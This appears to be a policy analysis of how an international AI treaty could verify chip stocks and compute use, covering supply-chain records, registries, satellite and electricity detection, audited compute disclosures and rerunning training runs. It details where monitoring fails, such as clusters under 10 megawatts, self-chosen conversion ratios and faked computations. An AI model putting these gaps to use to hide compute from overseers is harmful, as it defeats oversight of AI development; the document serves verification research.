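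Sales records from the listed companies would show none of Google's TPUs, which made up about a fifth of Epoch's world total at the end of 2025. They would also have missed the T-Head chips at the site shown on Chinese state television. Those chips were equivalent to roughly 2,500 H100s, more than 150 times the treaty's limit for an undeclared cluster. China Unicom bought them, but T-Head isn't on the list either.

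Sales records can omit even Nvidia's chips. Reuters reported that the company had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025.

The draft combines sales records with mandatory reporting, satellite images, inspections and informants. Intelligence agencies probably already know about Google's largest sites, so the gap in sales records matters more for small clusters, which are harder to find in other ways. Scher and colleagues rate supply chain tracking as very useful for international checks on clusters of every size down to 16 H100-equivalents. That rating seems too high for in-house chips unless the records come from further up the supply chain.

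Negotiators could fix this fairly easily by adding Broadcom, TSMC, the memory makers and Amazon's design partners to the list. Broadcom should have an invoice for every TPU it delivers to Google, and TSMC should know how many Trainium wafers it has made. TSMC is in Taiwan, whose diplomatic status complicates any treaty, but Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the inspection agency.

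### What a registry would add

Production records show how many chips left the factory, and a registry shows who has them and where. Inspectors need both to find out what is missing:

missing chips = chips made − chips registered − chips certified as destroyed

Suppose a registry listed only 720,000 of the roughly 800,000 TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026, and none had been destroyed. The missing 80,000 would amount to about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Running in BF16 at 40 percent utilization, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 15 days.

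Outside estimates are too rough for this subtraction. Even for one TPU model in one quarter, Epoch's range can span hundreds of thousands of chips. The registry would need factory records and a careful way to account for broken chips. The draft treaty counts a broken chip as working until inspectors have certified its destruction, so that nobody can write off a chip and keep using it.

### Chips with an owner and chips with an address

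Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use Epoch's public data to see how many existing chips outsiders can already account for. Of 20.2 million AI chips, Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them, or 78 percent. Its catalog of large data centers accounted for only 15 percent:

20.2 million × 15% ≈ 3.0 million chips in catalogued facilities

20.2 million − 15.7 million = 4.5 million chips not traced to a particular company

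Epoch attributes 1.12 million of the untraced chips to China as a whole and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million untraced. They take that million as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

The "chips" are probably H100-equivalents, since Epoch's total for the end of 2025 is about 20 million of those. A million H100-equivalents could be 5 million TPU v5e chips or 430,000 TPU v7 chips.

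The reduction from 4.5 million to one million is a judgment that the data don't establish. The total is also uncertain. Epoch estimates that the designers it leaves out could have almost 2 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice the proposed bound.

The bound also assumes that a hidden cluster would belong to an unknown owner. At least 12.7 million chips have a known owner but no place in the catalog, so a known owner could have an undeclared site. This is a particular problem for in-house chips. Epoch assigns every TPU to Google, so all TPUs count as traced even when nobody outside Google knows where they are.

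The figures are also old by now, since they leave out the chips shipped in 2026.

The low share of located chips makes the situation look worse than it is, because Epoch looked only for large facilities and used only public sources. A million H100-equivalents in one place would also be hard to hide, since they would need about a gigawatt of power.

### What satellites and electricity records can find

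Satellites detect data centers mainly by their cooling equipment. All chips turn electricity into heat, so the method works for in-house chips too. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent and compare four sizes of facility. The training times in the table assume BF16 precision and 40 percent utilization.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
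|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | 29 days | 293 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 293 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 8 years | 80 years |

A 10-megawatt facility fits into a building of about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a building this small with a row of them looks odd. A one-megawatt facility has the same cooling equipment as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A facility of a tenth of a megawatt fits into a 12-meter shipping container.

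Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts. They acknowledge that this rests on a single test, of an image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. The classifier found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, the largest of which had only 3.2 megawatts. The test included no facilities between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true limit could be lower. Intelligence agencies may also have better images. But finding known data centers is easier than searching a whole country, where analysts would also have to check every ordinary building that the classifier flagged by mistake.

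An image does not show which chips a data center holds, or whether it does AI work at all. A 10-megawatt site would hold about 6,700 H100-equivalents if it ran Trainium2s and about 11,000 if it ran OpenAI's Jalapeño, allowing 20 percent for cooling.

Electricity records have a similar limit. A data center uses a lot of power at a nearly constant rate, but so do smelters, chip factories and paper mills. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide. The United States also has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, averaging 75 megawatts each. Investigators could check a list of that length, especially with satellite images. At a tenth of a megawatt, there are 10,000 to 30,000 known data centers and far more ordinary businesses with similar electricity use.

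Utilities have to cooperate before anyone can read their records, and the records leave out power that a site generates for itself. Koopmanschap and Barten think no one can rule out undeclared sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if their owners are actively hiding them, though sites at the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

### Permits, inspections and informants

Building permits helped Epoch confirm the facilities in its catalog. They can show a site's size, power supply and cooling, which helps when a company builds a new facility for its own chips. They are less useful when a company puts new chips into existing servers, as Google did with its first TPUs.

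Inspectors who get inside can recognize accelerators by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory and their specialized circuits for matrix multiplication, and can count them even if they were never sold. But they wouldn't know the speed of an unannounced chip. The draft treaty sets its limit in H100-equivalents, so inspectors would have to get the specifications from the designer or test the chip themselves.

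Inspectors also need to know where to go and be allowed in. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, and the host can't refuse. Scher notes that no country has ever used this right. The draft treaty has a similar procedure, but inspections need approval from an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China, and the council's proactive decisions require consensus. If that rule covers inspection approvals, either country could block an inspection on its own territory.

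Informants may be the best source on in-house chips, because chip engineers, technicians and construction workers know about a project even if its owner never sells the chips. Informants revealed China's exascale supercomputers. But many people at Google must have known about the first TPU, and they had no reason to speak out, since Google wasn't breaking any law.

Scher suggests paying informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The SEC gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. How well this would work for AI depends on the size of the fines. Under California's SB 53, an informant would get at most $300,000 per violation, which is not much for a well-paid engineer who might never work in the industry again. The EU's AI Act has a much higher maximum fine, so the same percentage could bring an informant €4.5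 million or more.

### How soon these methods could be ready

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rates the technical feasibility of many such methods and estimates how long governments would need to design and introduce them. A "high" rating means Scher and Thiergart knew of no major technological obstacle.

| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
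|---|---|---|
| Registry of chip owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspection and monitoring of chip factories | High | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips in declared data centers | High | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images, visible and infrared | High | Under 1 year |
| Spies, whistleblowers and interviews | High | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of what enters and leaves data centers | High | Under 2 years |
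| Tracking of raw materials and parts | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Chips that report their location by exchanging signals with servers | High | 2–4 years |

Scher and Thiergart estimated these times by assuming that governments worldwide are as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates. The main obstacle so far has been political. Two years after they published the estimates, there appears to be no international chip registry, and the US order that would have required companies to report large clusters is no longer in force.

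A high rating also doesn't mean a method would find everything. Governments can take satellite images now, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that a treaty could rely mainly on searching for secret data centers. By their figures, more than 80 percent of data center electricity goes to work other than AI, so a search would mostly find data centers doing that other work. They would rather track chips from the factory, partly because fewer than 20 plants make the advanced ones.

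### Why the search keeps getting harder

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate that this number falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 H100s to train today would take 10,000 in about two years and 1,000 in about four. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, the number would fall to 1,000 in about two and a half years.

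Chips' computing power per watt also grows about 1.6-fold a year, which matters because the satellite limit is in megawatts. With both trends together, a training run that needs a 100-megawatt site today would fit into a 10-megawatt one after about 18 months if algorithms improve threefold a year, or after about a year if they improve sixfold.

Developers are getting better at training one model across several data centers. If a dangerous model requires 100,000 chips, inspectors who look only for sites of that size could miss a training run split among smaller ones.

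How much this matters depends on what governments want to prevent. If they are worried only about the most capable models at any given time, they can concentrate on the largest chip owners, who also benefit from better algorithms and will probably stay ahead. If they are worried about a fixed level of ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the number of places they have to search keeps growing.

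The draft treaty restricts research on algorithms, which would slow this down, but inspectors would struggle to enforce those restrictions by looking for hardware. Scher cites a finding that developers could have produced about half of the algorithmic innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents each. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

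Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other parts of a verification system do. Tracking new chips from the factory and monitoring known ones depend less on cluster size. If governments tracked every new chip, they would need to search for undeclared ones only once, when the agreement began. Any they missed would eventually wear out, but in the meantime better algorithms would make them more useful. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after two years 10,000 hidden H100s could train a model that would have taken 90,000 at the start.

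## Checking what declared chips were used for

A regulator can use a chip registry to see who has which chips and where, but not what the chips compute. In November 2026, Dean and Larsen (2026) proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that AI companies log everything their chips do, publish a summary every two weeks and have an outside auditor check it. A week earlier, Lifland (2026) had argued in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan for slowing AI development needs such audits. Both pieces appeared on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants companies to spend less compute on making AI more capable.

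### From a log to a disclosure

The log would count GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one accelerator of any kind occupied for an hour. Dean and Larsen's sample log includes TPU v7s and Trainium2s as well as Nvidia chips. Every entry would give the chip type, the time and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the company would also record the code and datasets, and link the entry to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. When a model answers requests, the company would record which model it was, how many tokens it processed and whether the results later go into training. It would also keep the transcript, unless it had promised the customer not to.

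The company then converts hours on different chips to one unit, such as H100-equivalents, estimates how much of its hardware was idle, and sorts the remaining hours by purpose. The most important category is capabilities research, which covers experiments on algorithms and data, training more capable models, and any other work that makes AI more capable, even if its main aim is safety.

Dean and Larsen give an invented example of the result, and a second version in which the company has moved most of its compute away from capabilities research:

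| Use of compute | Example disclosure | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer requests that feed back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving other customer requests | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The customer requests that feed back into training count as capabilities work, so the totals to compare are 66 and 20 percent. Dean and Larsen would go further and cap capabilities work at 15 percent from January 2027. They roughly estimate that the cap would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

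The example resembles the little that is public about one real company. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the filing splits a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of the money went to research and development, and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers. But a split in dollars weights each chip by what the company pays for it, so an hour on a cheap chip counts for less than an hour on an expensive one, even if both do the same work.

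Capabilities research is hard to define. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that the simplest workable definition would cover everything an AI company does. They reject it because they want companies to be free to spend compute on safety and on serving outside users. As a compromise, they count doubtful cases as capabilities research and ignore activities that use very little compute. They also want a definition that still works if companies relabel their projects to stay under a limit.

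### How the conversion ratio changes the shares

Suppose a company does its research on H100s and serves customers with an in-house chip that has the rated speeds of OpenAI's Jalapeño. In 8-bit arithmetic, one in-house chip counts as 1.7 H100s. But the in-house chip can also compute in a 4-bit format, which the H100 can't. If the company compares each chip in its own fastest format, one in-house chip counts as 6.8 H100s. Both ratios follow from published specifications.

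In two weeks the H100s spend 64 million hours on capabilities research and 17 million on everything except serving customers. The in-house chips spend 11.2 million hours serving customers. Then:

capabilities share = 64 ÷ (64 + 17 + 11.2 × conversion ratio)

A ratio of 1.7 gives 64 percent for capabilities research and 19 percent for serving customers, as in Dean and Larsen's example. If the ratio were 6.8, the company would report the same work as 41 percent capabilities research and 48 percent serving customers.

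The effect reverses if the in-house chips are used for capabilities research. The last column below shows a hypothetical case in which they are used for 37.6 million hours of that research and the H100s are used for 36 million hours of everything else.

| H100-equivalents per in-house chip | Capabilities share if in-house chips serve customers | Capabilities share if in-house chips do the research |
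|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 64% | 64% |
| 3.4 | 54% | 78% |
| 6.8 | 41% | 88% |

A company that wants to report little capabilities research would therefore prefer a high ratio for a chip that serves customers and a low one for a chip that does research. It could do this while reporting every hour accurately, and it might sincerely believe in the ratio it chose.

No single ratio is correct, because chips are good at different things. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a forum post, argues that even FLOP/s can be misleading, since one operation may do more useful work on one design than on another. Memory speed is no better as a general measure, because chips such as Groq's and Cerebras's keep data in memory on the chip, so the speed of the external memory that limits a GPU doesn't apply to them.

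The most meaningful ratio would come from running the same job on both chips and comparing the times, which outsiders can do only if they can get both. Customers have been able to try Google's TPU v7 since November 2025, but the first independent inference results came in September 2026, in SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026). According to the summary in Shan, Ibarra and Quilici's *The Iron(wood) Throne* (2026), the chip did up to 50 percent more work per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300 on one open model. To get a speed ratio from that figure, an auditor would still have to remove the effect of the prices.

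Google rents out the v7, so the delay was only ten months. OpenAI keeps Jalapeño for itself. When only the owner can measure a chip, the auditor has to either accept the owner's ratio or insist on a supervised test.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their conversion ratios, which would at least let readers spot an odd choice. But to recalculate the shares with a different ratio, readers would also need the hours for each type of chip in each category, which Dean and Larsen don't list among the things to publish. A company could also set its ratios in advance and keep them. People could still dispute the size of the shares, but changes between reports would be easier to interpret as long as the mix of chips stayed about the same.

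### Publication and outside audit

Along with the shares and ratios, each report would explain how the company made its estimate, how large the error might be and which discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside capabilities research. The company would choose them at random, with larger projects more likely to come up. If a tenth of the compute in that category really belonged under capabilities, the chance that at least one of the 30 came from the mislabeled tenth would be 96 percent:

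1 − 0.9³⁰ = 0.96

Readers would still have to recognize it from the description.

Dean and Larsen would first make the disclosure part of the safety framework that SB 53 already requires large developers to publish, then move it into financial reports or new regulations, where a false statement would have more serious consequences. Publication alone is a weak safeguard. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury tested 61 claims from the public disclosures of 12 AI developers and could directly verify only 21 percent from the information released with them.

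Lifland explains that an auditor has two separate jobs, to check that the compute in the log went where the company says it did and to make sure that no compute is missing from the log. Dean and Larsen don't think their basic procedure is robust enough for either job if a company has a strong reason to cheat. They believe that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent even then.

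If they mean 6 percent of a company's total compute, that would have been about 71,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic in December 2025, enough for 10²⁶ FLOP in 41 days in BF16 at 40 percent utilization. So such an audit could show quite well whether a company had cut its research by two-thirds, but could miss a training run large enough to cross California's threshold. The method is also very new. When Larsen and Dean (2026) introduced it on their blog, they wrote that they had published quickly because of the urgency and were not very confident in any given detail.

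### Rerunning parts of a training run

Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training runs in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In his scheme, firmware on each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model weights in the chip's memory. The fingerprint is a short number calculated from the weights, and it doesn't reveal them. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the code, the data and copies of the weights from various points in the run.

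An inspector later collects fingerprints from a sample of chips and asks the developer to show which training run each one came from. To check the answer, the inspector starts from one saved copy of the weights, repeats the next stretch of training with the recorded data and code, and compares the result with the next saved copy. Shavit also proposes tracking chips through the supply chain, so that nobody could train on chips outside the scheme.

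Sampling keeps the cost down. If 5 percent of the stretches in a record are false, an inspector who repeats 59 of them at random has a 95 percent chance of picking at least one:

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.95

This holds however long the training run was. If the record has 10,000 stretches of equal length, the inspector repeats only 0.6 percent of the work.

An honest rerun may not give exactly the same weights, which complicates the comparison. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the sum. If a chip keeps three digits, then 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Different chips add in different orders, and the resulting differences can grow over many training steps. *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism* identifies this as a key obstacle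 even between different types of GPU, and proposes training with more precision than the final model needs and controlling how the chips round. Without these measures, the inspector has to accept small differences, which makes a carefully falsified record harder to recognize.

Even a matching rerun may not be enough. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a developer might be able to fake the results of computations it never did, and that inspectors would need further tests to detect this.

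### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues include this kind of rerunning in a larger plan based on published research and 18 expert interviews. They ask whether the developer did the work it declared, whether that work followed the rules, whether the declared chips also did undeclared work, and whether there are undeclared chips. They describe six largely independent ways, which they call layers, to answer all four questions.

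| Layer | What it does | Readiness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips sign records of the work they do | Some features exist, but probably not secure enough | Possibly replacing millions of chips |
| Network taps | Devices record a sample of the data passing between chips | Strongest versions need new hardware | Up to one device per chip |
| Physical sensors | Meters record power use, heat or electromagnetic signals, and separate computers rerun some of the work | Several technical problems unsolved | Sensors and separate secure computers |
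| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations to inspectors | Usable soon | Low |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Usable soon | Low |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence on their own | In use for other treaties | Builds on existing agencies |

The chips' own security features would give the clearest view, because every other layer relies on inferring from outside what a chip is doing. The two most important features are secure boot and confidential computing. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, which can then log everything the chip does. Confidential computing lets an inspector run an agreed test on a developer's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Nvidia, Huawei, Google and Graphcore have built or announced versions of confidential computing, and the UK AI Security Institute has tried some of these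 tools with Anthropic.

But such features have a mixed security record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. Software updates usually can't fix a flaw in the circuits, so the owner may have to replace the chip. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Engineers can design network taps and physical sensors for security alone and add them to existing chips. The most thorough taps would have to read all the traffic between chips, which means redesigning networking hardware that is often proprietary or built into the same package as the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) develops the idea of recording a cluster's traffic so that its operator can't tamper with the record. It covers whether the declared work happened and whether the cluster did anything else, but not whether that work followed the rules.

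Sensors are less precise. Investigators would compare the power the chips used with the power the declared work should have needed. One sensor per server rack would be much cheaper than one per chip, but would leave more room for error. This is one reason Baker and colleagues limit their plan to projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

Whistleblower programs and interviews need no new technology, and large AI projects involve many people who could report a violation. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. Whistleblower programs and interviews would also make it riskier to tamper with technical checks. But nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal group, and AI may reduce the number of engineers who need to know about a project.

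On-site inspections play a smaller part in the plan. Baker and colleagues treat visits to find undeclared clusters as a supplement that a determined government could evade. Inspectors are more useful at known sites, where they can check that nobody has opened a sealed sensor or moved chips, and cameras can record activity between visits.

Opinions differ on how soon this could work. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) suggests that the amount of compute and its allocation can be verified now or in the near future. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a non-expert's overview from 1 December, concludes that the technical tools aren't ready. Both can be right, since a cooperative company could soon open its logs to an auditor, while rival governments would need sensors and secure computers that nobody has yet built at scale.

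### When the party being checked designed the chip

In-house chips cause the most trouble for on-chip security. Secure boot depends on someone approving the software, normally the chip's designer. Nvidia does this for an H100 in Meta's data center, so the approver is at least a different company from the operator, but Google fills both roles for a TPU in its own data center. An auditor reading that TPU's record of its work would be relying on circuits Google designed, firmware Google approved and signing keys Google may hold.

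Baker and colleagues discuss the same problem for agreements between the United States and China, where each side would distrust the other's chip suppliers. They suggest that the designer could hand the inspector the power to approve software. The inspector would then control the firmware but would still have to trust the circuits underneath it.

Anthropic, by contrast, uses chips that Google and Amazon designed, so it can't easily alter a TPU's firmware to hide something from an auditor. But Google and Amazon are investors in Anthropic as well as its suppliers, so they aren't entirely independent witnesses.

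Rerunning work is also harder. An inspector can buy H100s from a dealer, without telling the developer, and repeat the training on those. For a chip that its owner doesn't sell, the inspector has no independent copy. Baker and colleagues see three alternatives:

- The developer converts its code to run on the inspector's hardware. This gives an independent result, but rounding differences make it an approximate one, and the conversion takes work.
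- The inspector makes a mathematical model of the chip, checks it against physical measurements, and estimates how long the declared work should have taken.
- The inspector imitates the chip in software. One expert told them that this costs about 10,000 times as much as running the real chip.

At that rate, imitating one ten-thousandth of a training run would take as much computation as the whole run, so imitation is practical only for very small tests. Converting the code seems the most useful of these methods for checking training. It would be easier for a developer that already trains on several kinds of chip, as Anthropic does, than for one whose software runs only on its own chips.

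### Sensors, supervised tests and specifications in escrow

Power meters and network taps don't rely on the chip's own account of its work, so they are the obvious choice for hardware that the inspector doesn't trust. But an inspector who wants to know how much a chip computed has to convert the energy reading:

operations done = energy used × operations per unit of energy

An inspector can meter the electricity used by any type of chip, but must know how much computation the chip does per unit of electricity to work out how much it could have done. Many customers have measured this figure for merchant chips, but for an in-house chip it may come only from the owner. If the owner reports half the true figure, the declared work will seem to account for all the electricity when the chips could have done twice as much.

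Inspectors can get the missing figure from a supervised test, in which they pick chips at random from the data center, run a known job on them and measure the time and power. The same test would give a conversion ratio for Dean and Larsen's disclosures. Inspectors could also keep a small group of the developer's chips in a place they control and connect them to processors and network equipment from suppliers they trust. Those chips would still have the developer's design, so any function hidden in the circuits would be in the inspectors' copies too. Comparing their results with those from other types of hardware would help reveal it.

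*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a design in which neither side has to trust the other's digital components. Network taps record the work, several computers repeat parts of it and check each other's results, and guards or cameras protect the equipment. This suits in-house chips well because it doesn't rely on data the chips produce about their own use. The overview's author doubts, in the forum version, that checking only totals, such as a model's training compute or the split between training and inference, would be enough. The same doubt applies to Dean and Larsen's disclosures if governments want to use them in a treaty and not just to compare companies.

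The designer could also put the chip's specifications in escrow with a third party, who would let the auditor use them without publishing them. Baker and colleagues propose extensive design disclosures, though not escrow specifically, combined with scans of real chips to check that they match the disclosed designs. Comparing a scan with the design files is an unsolved research problem.

TSMC has the physical layout of every TPU and Trainium chip it makes, so an auditor could compare chips from a data center with that independent copy if the customer agreed. Secretly changing the layout would be difficult because such a change at a chip factory normally requires several people's approval and leaves a paper trail. The foundry's files don't include later firmware, so an auditor could use them to confirm a chip's capabilities but not how its owner has programmed it.

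One advantage of in-house chips is that the company designing them could add better logging or network taps without persuading a supplier. Google could do this in its next TPU, whereas a developer that buys from Nvidia has to take what Nvidia offers.

Supervised tests look like the best place to start for a company audit, because they need the least new technology and would make both the conversion ratios and the power readings more reliable. Governments checking a rival would also need taps and scans, since a chip that behaves normally during a test might behave differently afterwards.

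### What the checks would expose

An auditor with full access to Dean and Larsen's log would see a developer's training code, its datasets and many of its customers' conversations. A leak could destroy much of the company's lead over its competitors and harm its users. For in-house chips, the design is also a secret. Google withheld even the exact area of its first TPU chip, and full design files would reveal far more.

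The public report could also give rivals and suppliers useful commercial information. If a company's research share jumped from one fortnight to the next, rivals could guess that it had started a large training run. Readers need the hours for each chip type to check the conversion, but those hours would also reveal roughly how many in-house chips the company was running. Nvidia could use that information in price negotiations.

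Companies could delay publication or report less often, though either would lengthen the disclosure lag. Lifland regards public disclosure as desirable but not essential, so companies could also give the details only to the auditor. For the most sensitive material, Baker and colleagues suggest a secure computer that each side guards against the other. The inspector supplies the machine and makes sure it works correctly. The developer controls everything that leaves the room and lets out only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail".

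That arrangement protects models and data better than it protects hardware, because an inspector who tests, scans or meters a chip inevitably learns something about it. For Chinese chips, the consequences could go beyond lost sales, because American inspectors who looked closely at a Huawei accelerator might learn which foreign factories or memory makers helped build it. Washington could then sanction those suppliers.
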